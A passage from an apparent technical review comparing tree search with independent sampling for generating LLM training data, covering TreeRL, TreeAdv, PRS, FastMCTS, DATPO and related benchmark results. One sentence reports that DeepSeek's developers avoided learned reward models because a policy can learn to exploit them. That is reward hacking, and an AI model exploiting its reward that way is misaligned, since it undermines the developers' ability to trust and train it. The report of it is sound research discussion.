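A developer can also train on the tree directly, without extracting a dataset. Many reinforcement learning systems for language models use GRPO, an algorithm in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in a response if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The updated policy then generates new responses.

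GRPO gives every token in a note the same advantage, even if some parts are better than others. The four landlord notes have an average score of 0.45. A+A2 scores below that, so GRPO would discourage all of it, including the good opening. B+B1 scores slightly above average, so GRPO would encourage its legalistic opening. A search tree makes it possible to judge an opening by all the notes that begin with it.

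Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how closely this resembles training on sibling pairs. They assume that every continuation from a node either wins or loses. Under that assumption, both step-level DPO and GRPO within a single tree change the policy's weights in the direction

$$w\,\big(\nabla \log p_{\text{win}} - \nabla \log p_{\text{loss}}\big),$$

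and only the factor $w$ differs. In GRPO it is $p_{\text{win}}\,p_{\text{loss}}$, which is largest when the policy is equally likely to win or lose from that node. The noise problem carries over as well. A tree with few responses gives an unreliable average, so Ji and colleagues add a second advantage calculated over all the trees for the prompt.

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, first have the policy write six complete responses. In each of these they find the two tokens about which the policy was least certain, often words such as "Since", "But" or "Wait", and write two new continuations from each. This gives 30 responses for roughly the tokens of 16 independent ones. The value $V$ of a step is the share of correct answers among the $n$ responses that contain it, and its reward is

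$$\frac{\big[V - V_{\text{root}}\big] + \big[V - V_{\text{parent}}\big]}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The first bracket compares the step with the average for the whole problem, and the second compares it with the previous step. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps steps that appear in many responses from dominating the training.

*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It calculates each response's ordinary GRPO advantage, then gives each token the average advantage of all the responses that share it. This equals the first bracket of TreeRL's formula divided by the standard deviation. The table applies both rules to the landlord tree, using average scores as values.

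| Sentence | Value | TreeRL | TreeAdv, before dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaking since Monday | 0.6 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| A1: send a plumber | 0.9 | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| A2: might like to know | 0.3 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| B: responsible for repairs | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| B1: please have it fixed | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| B2: stop paying rent | 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.35 |

Both rules now encourage opening A and discourage opening B, whichever ending follows.

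Hou and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on known answers. Before this training, Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 36.0 per cent on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Training on independent responses raised the average to 41.6 per cent, and TreeRL raised it to 44.5. GLM4-9B's average rose from 24.7 per cent to 27.2 with independent responses and to 29.3 with TreeRL, although TreeRL did slightly worse than independent responses on two of the six benchmarks.

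Most of the gain seems to depend on the tree supplying more responses for the same number of generated tokens, more than on better credit for individual steps. When Hou and colleagues trained Qwen on only 16 of the 30 responses, with the same step rewards, the average fell to 41.3, no better than with 16 independent responses. Training on the extra responses takes more computation, and generating them took about twice as long because current software is not optimised for branching.

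TreeAdv is a cleaner test of step-level credit because it trains on 16 responses per prompt, the same number as its baselines. Cao and colleagues applied it to several Qwen3 models with GRPO and a related algorithm, GSPO. It raised the average over ten benchmarks in all 12 comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.1 points, and shortened the models' answers in 8 of them. With GRPO, for example, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode went from 60.6 to 62.0 per cent while its answers shrank from 15,693 tokens to 12,073. The accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic for every method because Cao and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks.

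The TreeAdv paper also tested TreeRL and got very different results from the original paper. On Qwen3-8B-Base, TreeRL reached 20.6 per cent, compared with 31.0 for plain GRPO and 31.7 for TreeAdv. On two instruction-tuned models, it barely improved on the starting point. Either TreeRL's gains depend on the model and settings, or the TreeAdv team's version of it was poorly tuned.

How much the responses should share also depends on the model. With 16 responses per prompt, an instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B learned best when all came from one tree. The base model stopped improving early with one tree and did best with four, which gave it a wider range of openings.

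## Whether search gives higher-quality data than sampling

Researchers who report that search produces "higher-quality" data may mean any of four things:

- *Proxy reward:* the responses get higher scores from the reward model that selected them.
- *Independent preference:* a judge that had no part in the selection prefers them.
- *Correctness:* more of them pass a verifier.
- *Training value:* a model trained on them does better on new prompts.

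Only the training value of the data can show whether a search was worth running, because the data is meant to train a model. Proxy reward, preference and correctness are easier to measure, but any of them can rise while training value stays the same. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the landlord note found by best-of-16 and 2.1 to the one found by search. The second note may just be longer and more flattering. Even if tenants prefer it and all its facts are right, a policy that already writes such notes most of the time will learn little from it. Correct answers also differ in training value, as Liu, Qian and Chen found with problems that models solved only after a first failure.

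### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair comparison, search and sampling use the same prompts, scorer and computing budget. The same model is then trained on each dataset, and the resulting models are tested with a measure that neither method optimised. Budgets are hard to match because most studies count only generated tokens. Search also involves reading drafts or prefixes, scoring more text, and waiting for each round to finish before starting the next.

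The two datasets should also be the same size, but this can conflict with comparing the methods at the same token budget. Suppose 25,000 tokens yield three correct solutions by sampling and six by search. Training on all the solutions from each method shows which set is more useful for the same number of tokens, which is what a developer deciding how to spend a budget needs to know. Testing whether search finds better individual solutions requires training on three from each method.

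### Revising drafts

PRS, which spends part of its budget on drafts and the rest on revising the best one, has been evaluated on proxy reward, independent preference and training value. For proxy reward, Ye and Ng used nine policies to sample 8 to 128 responses to each of 100 prompts, then averaged the three highest scores per prompt. PRS scored higher than independent sampling, and its lead grew with the number of responses. This result is weak evidence of better responses by itself, because PRS used the same reward model to choose which draft to revise and to score the final responses.

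Splitting the budget evenly between drafts and revisions scored much higher than spending it all on drafts or on revisions of a single draft. But with Tulu-2-13b-DPO, the best revision outscored the best draft in fewer than half the cases, whereas a second batch of fresh drafts of the same size would have done so half the time.

The test of independent preference isolates the effect of revision well because the two methods differed only in that half of the PRS responses revised an earlier one. Both methods generated the same number of responses, with no preference or feedback in the prompts. The same reward model picked each method's best response, and a separate judge model evaluated it. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and plain win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

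| Policy | Test | Independent sampling, 32 responses | PRS, 32 responses | PRS, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 32.9% | 36.7% | 35.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | AlpacaEval 2 | 57.6% | 59.9% | 58.4% |
| Mistral-Large | Arena-Hard | 79.1% | 80.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 68.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
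| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 63.9% | 65.4% | 62.1% |

PRS beat independent sampling in all six comparisons at 32 responses. With 16 responses, it still beat independent sampling with 32 in five of the six. The gains are modest, and on AlpacaEval 2 they depend partly on the length correction. Without it, PRS scored 20.0 per cent for Mistral-7B, against 20.6 per cent for independent sampling.

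To measure how useful the data was for training, Ye and Ng fine-tuned Llama-2-13B for three rounds. Each round used 10,000 new prompts with 16 responses per prompt, and the model trained on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In this experiment PRS also added a preference to every prompt, which at test time was a sentence asking for detailed, in-depth answers. Two intermediate versions separate the effect of the added preference from that of search. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of three older OpenAI models.

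| Training data | Against davinci-3 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 80.4% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Independent sampling, preference added only at test time | 82.6% | 59.1% | 30.8% |
| Independent sampling, preference in training and testing | 85.1% | 64.3% | 39.2% |
| PRS, preference in training and testing | 86.9% | 72.4% | 43.2% |

Against ChatGPT, the whole method gained 22.6 points over plain independent sampling, but search accounts for only 8.0 of them. Search accounts for 1.8 of the 6.5 points gained against davinci-3 and 4.0 of the 19.9 gained against GPT-4. Most of the improvement therefore came from the added preference, which takes almost no extra computation.

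Even the part of the gain credited to the search is uncertain. The comparisons with ChatGPT and GPT-4 used 200 prompts each, so an 8-point difference is less than two standard errors. Unlike the other models, the PRS model was also trained on examples of how to revise a draft. The judge was not fully independent, because the reward model that guided the search was trained on GPT-4's preferences.

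The model trained on plain independent samples stopped improving after the first of the three rounds. The PRS model kept improving, but so did the model trained on independent samples with the preference added. Search is therefore not needed to explain the continued progress.

A smaller experiment on news summaries gives firmer evidence. Ye and Ng generated 64 summaries for each of 2,500 articles and scored them with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. PRS and independent sampling received the same three keywords for each article. Training on the best summaries from PRS gave an average ROUGE score of 29.0 on new articles, compared with 28.4 for independent sampling. The difference is small but statistically clear over five runs. ROUGE both guided the search and measured the results, so the experiment shows what search can do when its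 scorer is correct by definition.

### Tree search with known answers

Mathematics offers a reliable scorer that isn't also the final test. FastMCTS is a tree search that checks complete solutions against known answers, so it does not need the trained process reward model that guides earlier systems such as ReST-MCTS* (2024). Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *FastMCTS*, designed it to produce training data cheaply. It changes ordinary Monte Carlo tree search in three ways:

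1. *It keeps every rollout.* Ordinary tree search uses a rollout to estimate a node's value and then throws the text away. FastMCTS adds all the steps of the rollout to the tree, where they can serve as training data and as places to branch.
2. *It can stop partway down the tree.* If nearly all or very few of the solutions through a node are correct, the search branches there instead of moving on to a deeper node.
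3. *It explores less where success is rare.* The search multiplies the exploration bonus by the node's success rate. Below a node with a low success rate, it concentrates on the few branches that have worked.

The search branches near the start on easy problems and behaves much like independent sampling. On hard problems, it uses more of its budget to continue partial solutions that have already led to a correct answer.

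Li and colleagues generated data with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for 46,000 English and 50,000 Chinese mathematics problems. The same model checked final answers against the known ones and rejected solutions with faulty steps or guessed answers.

| Problems | Method | Tokens generated per problem | Correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Independent sampling | 27,800 | 3.46 |
| English | FastMCTS | 26,200 | 5.88 |
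| Chinese | Independent sampling | 18,200 | 8.15 |
| Chinese | FastMCTS | 17,400 | 13.70 |

FastMCTS found about 70 per cent more correct solutions than independent sampling while using slightly fewer tokens, though solutions from one tree share some of their text. The advantage was much smaller in another test on 300 problems from the AIME competition. When each method produced 25 solutions per problem, FastMCTS averaged 7.95 correct ones and independent sampling 7.22. FastMCTS solved 61.7 per cent of the problems and independent sampling 61.3 per cent.

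FastMCTS uses a different random set of worked examples in the prompt for each new branch. In a separate comparison at matched token counts, FastMCTS solved a larger share of problems, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the varied examples. This advantage does not depend on tree search, since independent sampling could vary its examples too.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the English solutions, limiting the number used for each problem. Before this fine-tuning, the model averaged 49.7 per cent over eight benchmarks.

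| Maximum solutions per problem | Examples from sampling | Accuracy after sampling | Examples from FastMCTS | Accuracy after FastMCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111,000 | 52.4% | 132,000 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 167,000 | 52.0% | 223,000 | 54.7% |
| 16 | 197,000 | 52.7% | 288,000 | 55.6% |

At the highest limit, search gained 2.9 points with about the same amount of generation. The paper's headline gain of 3.9 points includes an extra round of DPO that the sampling data did not get.

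The gain does not seem to come from having more examples. Training on the smallest FastMCTS dataset (132,000 examples) gave a score 2.1 points higher than training on the largest sampling dataset (197,000). Adding more sampled solutions per problem barely helped. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the balance of the data, since FastMCTS found proportionally more solutions to hard problems, while sampling mostly added solutions to easy ones.

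The size of the gain is less certain than the averages suggest. About three quarters of the 2.9 points comes from two small tests, where the model trained on search data solved three more problems out of 30 and three more out of 40. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain is 1.0 point. The Chinese data also favour search, but on the 69 problems from the 2024 university entrance exam, search led by only one problem at every limit.

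### Tree search with a reward model

For open-ended questions, the search must rely on a reward model. *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general questions and instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a batch of complete responses to each prompt, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored them. The search then built a tree for up to 20 rounds, with each step being a paragraph. It stopped early if a response scored 1.3 times as high as the best of the first batch.

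The same base model was trained on three datasets of 78,000 responses each. For each prompt, one dataset contained the greedily decoded response, another the best response from the first batch, and the third the best response from the search.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.5% | 17.8% | 18.1% |
| Best of the first batch | 21.9% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
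| Best found by search | 23.1% | 25.0% | 25.9% |

This is a direct test of training value with equal data size, and search did better on every measure. But search could generate more responses. Best-of-N had only the responses that search started with, while search could continue for up to 20 more rounds. More independent samples would also have raised the best score, so the experiment can't show whether branching was a good use of the extra tokens. Search's length-controlled win rate was only 1.1 points higher than best-of-N's, about one standard deviation by the paper's figures. Its plain win rate was 4.5 points higher, so part of the improvement may come from a preference for longer answers.

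The stopping rule, as described, would also prevent any search for the prompts with the worst first responses. The reward model's scores ran from about −10 to 20, and multiplying a negative score by 1.3 lowers it. If the best response in the first batch scored −2, the target would be −2.6, which that response already exceeds, so the search would not start.

After a further stage of DPO on 55,000 pairs, the model's length-controlled win rate reached 49.7 per cent. Chan and colleagues did not train a matching model on pairs from independent sampling, so this much higher win rate is not evidence that search gives better data than sampling.

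### A result against tree search

*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reports lower best scores from search than from sampling, although search used 4.85 times as much compute. Training on data from Monte Carlo tree search gave best scores of 79.0 per cent on GSM8K and 50.8 per cent on MATH, compared with 80.7 and 52.2 per cent for independent sampling. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 76.1 and 48.2 per cent.

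Sampling and search each produced five solutions per problem. Dokmeci and colleagues kept only problems with two or three correct solutions, and paired the highest-scoring correct solution with the highest-scoring incorrect one. They trained on 1,097 pairs from sampling or 1,586 from search, using four algorithms. These included ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The table gives the best score for each combination.

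| Training algorithm | GSM8K, sampling | GSM8K, search | MATH, sampling | MATH, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.7% | 76.7% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 79.0% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| DPO | 77.6% | 77.8% | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| SimPO | 80.7% | 78.0% | 50.8% | 50.6% |

On GSM8K, sampling was better only with SimPO. Most of the differences on MATH are within the noise of a 500-problem test, and all the figures are biased upward because they come from the best training epoch. The stronger evidence against the search data is that training on it was unstable. With SimPO, accuracy on MATH fell from 50.6 per cent after the first epoch to 9.0 per cent after the fifth, and with DPO it fell to 37.8 per cent. Models trained on sampled pairs stayed near or above 47 per cent. Dokmeci and colleagues suggest that the pairs from search contained conflicting signals.

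The search ran only two simulations per problem, to a depth of one step, which are the default settings of an open-source tool. Two simulations give almost no information about which branches are promising. The search also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while the baseline used 2.0 with limits on unlikely tokens, so branching was not the only difference between the two methods. The study is good evidence against running a tree search on default settings, but weak evidence against a larger search with a reliable scorer.

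The compute ratio is also doubtful. It appears to compare a whole search, with eight model calls and 2,336 generated tokens, with one sampled solution, which is 482 tokens including its prompt. But the baseline sampled five solutions of 364 tokens each, or 1,820 tokens in total. If one search produced all five of its solutions, as the description of the method implies, it generated only about 1.3 times as many tokens as the baseline.

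The best data came from Diversified-ThinkSolve, a much simpler method that asks the model for five approaches to a problem and then for a solution that follows each one. A model trained on these solutions reached 83.2 per cent on GSM8K and 52.4 per cent on MATH. As with the added preference in PRS, a better prompt improved the data more than branching did.

### How far independent sampling can go

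DeepSeek's R1 shows that a pipeline without tree search can produce a strong reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers first trained R1-Zero with GRPO, drawing 16 independent responses to each question and rewarding them by fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. For R1 itself, the developers added rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning.

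The developers chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, either to score finished responses or to score single steps. They had found that a policy can learn to exploit such models in large-scale training, and retraining the models takes more computation. Without a learned reward model, a tree search would lose its usual guide and have to rely on rollouts, which take a lot of computation.

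R1-Zero also learned to do some searching within a single response. As training went on, its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its steps, reconsidered them and tried alternatives, which leaves less for an outside search to do. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that independent sampling can produce very large gains when the policy keeps improving and a verifier supplies the reward. Search might still have added to those gains, because the paper does not compare this training with training on the results of a search.

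### Search with a fixed token budget

Work from 2026 suggests that some earlier searches did badly because they used their tokens poorly. An ordinary tree search follows the same rule until its token budget runs out, so it may open new branches near the end and have no tokens left to complete them. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) introduced a version that changes its behaviour as the budget shrinks.

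Let $\rho$ be the share of the token budget that remains, so that it falls from 1 to 0 during the search. From a node $p$, the search scores each existing child $s$ by

$$\bar{Q}(s,\rho) + \rho\,c\,P(s \mid p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_p}{m_s}},$$

where $m_p$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of nodes in the parts of the tree that start at $p$ and $s$, and $P(s \mid p)$ is a prior based on the children's scores. Multiplying the exploration bonus by $\rho$ makes it disappear as the tokens run out.

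$\bar{Q}$ is the average score of the nodes in the subtree that starts at $s$, with a bonus for unfinished nodes that are close to an answer. The bonus is $(1-\rho)$ times the node's depth, divided by the depth at which answers usually appear. If answers usually appear at depth 8, a node at depth 4 gets no bonus at the start and 0.4 when 80 per cent of the budget has been used. The search can also add a new child to $p$. It scores this option as the mean of the existing children's scores plus $\rho$ times their variance, so it is most likely to widen the tree early in the search, at nodes whose children's scores vary widely.

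Miyamoto and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and independent sampling at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 generated tokens per problem. They used a process reward model to score the nodes and to choose the final answer for every method. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three token budgets. The MATH problems are from the hardest of the benchmark's five levels.

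| Policy | Test | Independent sampling | Ordinary tree search | Budget-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Ordinary tree search lost to independent sampling in five of the six rows, in line with the work of Cinquin and colleagues. Budget-guided search won all six, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. In the 18 comparisons at individual budgets, it beat independent sampling 14 times, tied three times and lost once. These comparisons count only generated tokens, not the compute used to read prompts and run the reward model.

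Budget-guided search looks far better when measured by the number of correct answers it produces. With Llama-3.1-8B and 30,000 tokens per problem, it produced 414 correct answers to the AIME problems, compared with 48 from independent sampling. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that this would make the method suitable for generating data, even though it reaches an answer of any kind on fewer problems.

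The count of 414 answers overstates the amount of new training material. The search chose a correct final answer for only about six of the 60 problems, compared with about three for independent sampling, so most of the 414 answers probably belong to a few problems. The search can also continue from a finished answer by prompting the model to think again, so one branch may contain the same answer several times. Nobody trained a model on these answers, so the study measures their correctness but not their value as training data.

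An additional test on 120 physics questions shows how much the scorer matters. No suitable reward model was available, so Miyamoto and colleagues estimated each node's value from five rollouts checked against the reference answer. With this scorer, ordinary tree search beat independent sampling by 23.7 to 14.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 32.6 to 24.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

The correct answers guided the search, so this set-up is realistic for generating training data but not for deployment. The compute comparison is weaker, because the budget as defined counts the tokens that extend the tree but apparently not those in the rollouts. With five rollouts per unfinished node, the rollout tokens could easily outnumber those in the tree.

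### When search pays

Search is most likely to help on problems with known answers that the policy solves only occasionally. If the policy nearly always succeeds, independent sampling already supplies plenty of correct solutions. If it never succeeds, every rollout fails and the search has no basis for preferring one prefix over another. Between these extremes, tree search can reuse prefixes that have led to correct solutions. In the English data of Li and colleagues, FastMCTS generated about 4,500 tokens per correct solution, compared with 8,000 for independent sampling.

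That saving also limits the value of the search, because a developer could get as many correct solutions by sampling 1.8 times as much, with simpler software and no shared prefixes. The extra samples would still favour easy problems, but the developer could offset this by sampling hard problems more. Nobody has yet compared FastMCTS with independent sampling that samples harder problems more, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires tree search.

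For open-ended writing, the evidence for revising the best draft is stronger than the evidence for tree search guided by a reward model. In the PRS experiments, revision improved independent preference without generating more responses, whereas the search that gave Chan and colleagues their favourable result generated more text than its baseline. Before adopting revision, a developer should check that the policy's revisions of its best draft beat an equal number of fresh drafts.

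Search also has to produce better data than sampling with the same compute, so a search that uses about six times as much compute as best-of-16 has to beat best-of-100. Prompt changes that take little compute are worth trying first, since stating a preference, asking for several approaches and varying the worked examples all helped in these experiments.

Search improves training data only slightly in comparisons that are close to fair. FastMCTS added 2.9 points at equal generation cost, much of it from two short tests, and PRS added about half a point on summaries. Kim and colleagues found similarly small gains with carefully matched preference pairs. All these experiments trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that had not learned to reason at length. Stronger policies may gain less because they correct more of their own mistakes, but they may gain more on problems they still rarely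 solve, if a verifier can recognise a correct solution.

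## Whether search gives more diverse data than sampling

Developers want training data that is varied as well as good, because a response that nearly copies one already in the training set adds little. Search can produce more varied responses than independent sampling, but a search that prunes by score often produces less varied ones.

Researchers use the word "diversity" for several things. Solutions to the same problem, such as adding the first 100 odd numbers, can differ in wording, notation and layout. They can also differ in method: one uses the formula for an arithmetic series, another pairs 1 with 199 and 3 with 197, and a third arranges the numbers as layers of a growing square. They can end in different answers, though here any answer other than 10,000 is wrong. Diversity can also refer to how many problems a batch of samples solves at least once, which pass@k measures.

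### Different words, same method

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, show how easily solutions can differ in wording but not in method. They count two correct solutions as different in method if they use different mathematical tools, or set up or represent the problem differently. They then reworded solutions without changing the method and compared them using two standard measures, one based on shared word pairs and one on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). On both measures, reworded solutions with the same method scored as further apart than original solutions with different methods.

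Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by method so that they could count the methods directly. Its judgements matched human labels for 85 per cent of pairs of solutions. The table shows the results of training two Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, with and without a bonus for varied wording.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Methods per 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
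| 3B, before training | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| 3B, GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| 3B, with wording bonus | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| 7B, before training | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| 7B, GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| 7B, with wording bonus | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.52 |

Coverage rose while the number of methods fell, although the two were measured on different sets of problems. The bonus made the wording more varied, but about 81 per cent of the added variety came from solutions that used the same method.

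Lee and colleagues compared candidate sets of equal size and found that those with a greater variety of methods gave better results under majority voting, best-of-N and pass@k. The benefit depends on whether the model can carry out the alternative methods.

Stronger models also return to the same few methods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 80 competition problems. Each model solved at least 95 per cent of the problems when asked for one solution. When asked for several methods, each gave between 110 and 184 valid ones across the set, while solutions from a human forum contained 217. On 20 of the problems, three runs of the strongest model recovered only 39 of the 55 human methods. The forum is a high standard because it pools many people's ideas, but repeated runs added few methods, so search might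 still help.

### Why a spread of rewards is not diversity

Ye and Ng plot the rewards of 128 responses from PRS and from independent sampling. A wider spread in such a plot does not necessarily mean that the texts are more varied, because a reward reduces a whole text to one number. Four notes that make the same request to a landlord can score −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 because of their tone, while four notes with different requests can all score 0.9.

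Revision can even widen the spread while making the responses more alike. Suppose the drafts' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The revisions all start from one draft, so they vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.8, but their mean is 1. An equal mix of drafts and revisions has a variance of

$$\frac{1^2 + 0.8^2}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 1.07,$$

compared with 1 for drafts alone. The spread grows only because the revisions score higher.

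### How a tree widens or narrows the choice

An exploration bonus can help a search develop rare approaches. Suppose 2 per cent of the policy's solutions to the odd-number problem use the growing square. Eight independent samples have a 15 per cent chance of including one. If a search already has that opening in its tree, it can run as many rollouts from there as from the most common opening. But a search that finds its openings by ordinary sampling is just as likely to miss this one. The bonus in PUCT is also proportional to the policy's probability for each step, so it still favours common openings.

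Shared prefixes and pruning make the data less diverse. Suppose the policy solves a problem by one of three methods, using the formula 60 per cent of the time, pairing 25 per cent and the square 15 per cent, and that the opening settles the method. A tree search samples four openings, keeps the two with the highest scores and writes four endings for each, so its eight solutions use at most two methods.

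```
Eight independent samples     Tree with eight leaves

formula: 5                    formula  -> 4 endings
pairing: 2                    pairing  -> 4 endings
square:  1                    formula  -> pruned
                              square   -> pruned

3 methods                     2 methods
```

Eight independent samples contain 2.63 methods on average, while the eight leaves of a tree that keeps two openings at random contain 1.56. Pruning by score can reduce the number of methods further. If the scorer always ranks formula openings highest, all eight leaves use the formula in 82 per cent of trees. Less diversity is lost when the policy can change method later in the solution.

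Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, measured this loss in a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked response and fills in tokens throughout it over 128 steps. On GSM8K, their search ran eight candidates for 64 steps, kept the one that a process reward model scored highest, and completed it in eight ways. They also tried resampling, which picks survivors at random, weighted by score, so several candidates can survive. All three methods in the table used about the same computation.

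| Method | Different final answers per problem | Problems with at least one correct candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent samples | 4.31 | 81.1% |
| Keep only the highest-scoring candidate | 1.75 | 67.3% |
| Resample by score | 3.95 | 77.9% |

The search ended with fewer final answers, and the 13.8-point fall in coverage shows that it pruned some candidates that would have led to correct ones. Keeping more candidates reduces this risk. In a separate analysis of stored samples, keeping only the top candidate midway removed every path to a correct answer in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent when keeping the top four. These losses may be larger or smaller in ordinary language models, but completing one prefix eight times limits variety in them too.

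### Where to branch

Branching at the first token avoids shared prefixes. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) found that the first token affects the whole response, even though it is usually a word such as "First" or "Let". On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most probable first token an average probability of 65 per cent and its twentieth most probable about one in 77,000. When they forced the model to start with the twentieth, it still solved 85.4 per cent of problems, compared with 87.7 per cent for the most probable.

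REFT takes the 20 most probable first tokens, picks four with equal probability, and generates two responses from each. The REFT paper compares this method with LATR, a lookahead method that branches where the policy is uncertain and prunes branches whose text remains too similar. The table shows GSM8K results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after GRPO training on eight responses per problem.

| Responses used in training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
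|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 80.1% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Independent samples | 84.5% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| LATR | 84.6% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| REFT's rule at the most uncertain of the first 64 tokens | 85.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| REFT | 86.3% | 96.1% | 99.4% |

LATR improved pass@8, but its pass@64 was lower than the starting model's. The gap between LATR and independent sampling at pass@64 is only about 12 of the 1,319 test problems. It may arise because LATR compares branches by edit distance, which measures differences in wording rather than method. REFT took about as long per training step as independent sampling, while LATR and two methods that vary the temperature took 1.34 to 4.81 times as long.

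Branching later can also help if the search picks its branching points well. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found that a policy's most uncertain tokens often cluster in one short passage, so a search that branches at those tokens keeps rewriting that passage. Branching at the start of the most uncertain sentences instead raised the share of problems solved at least once from 12.0 to 17.3 per cent with the same generation budget. The difference between sibling branches, measured with embeddings, hardly changed, so it was a poor predictor of coverage.

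Their training method, DATPO, also gives hard problems larger trees. It first samples $N$ complete responses and calculates the share $V$ that are correct. From each response, it then branches at $K$ points, with $B$ new continuations at each, where

$$K = \lceil K_{\max}(1-V)\rceil, \qquad B = \lceil B_{\max}(1-V)\rceil.$$

The tree has up to $N(1+KB)$ finished responses. With $N = 4$, $K_{\max} = 2$ and $B_{\max} = 4$, a problem that the policy always solves gets no extra responses. One that it solves three times in four gets 8 responses in total, and one that it never solves gets 36.

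Yu and colleagues compared DATPO with GRPO and TreeRL, using a similar number of generated tokens per problem. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with $k$ equal to 8 on one and 64 on the others.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B, pass@k | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 37.3% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| GRPO, independent samples | 20.7% | 48.2% | 30.1% | 58.3% |
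| TreeRL | 21.7% | 46.1% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| DATPO | 22.4% | 54.9% | 31.3% | 60.4% |

TreeRL had lower coverage than independent sampling for both models, so using a tree does not by itself ensure higher coverage. DATPO's allocation by difficulty may explain part of its advantage. In separate GRPO experiments, drawing more samples per problem raised pass@256 when the training problems were hard but lowered it when they were easy.

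DATPO also adds a bonus for successful branches that differ from their siblings, and reduces it to zero during training. Removing the bonus lowered pass@8 on 500 MATH problems only from 81.7 to 81.4 per cent. Keeping it at full strength throughout training raised pass@8 to 82.0 per cent but lowered the accuracy of single answers from 63.5 to 61.5 per cent.

### Which models gain from depth

A search also has to divide its budget between trying more approaches (breadth) and developing the most promising one (depth). Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know Thy Reasoner* that the best balance depends on how widely the policy's responses are spread across approaches.

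Suppose a single response succeeds with probability $\bar\theta$ on average and $\theta^*$ if it uses the best approach. $N$ independent samples all fail with probability $(1-\bar\theta)^N$. If a search spends a share $\alpha$ of the samples on finding the best approach and the rest on using it, those remaining samples all fail with probability $(1-\theta^*)^{(1-\alpha)N}$. Search therefore does at least as well if

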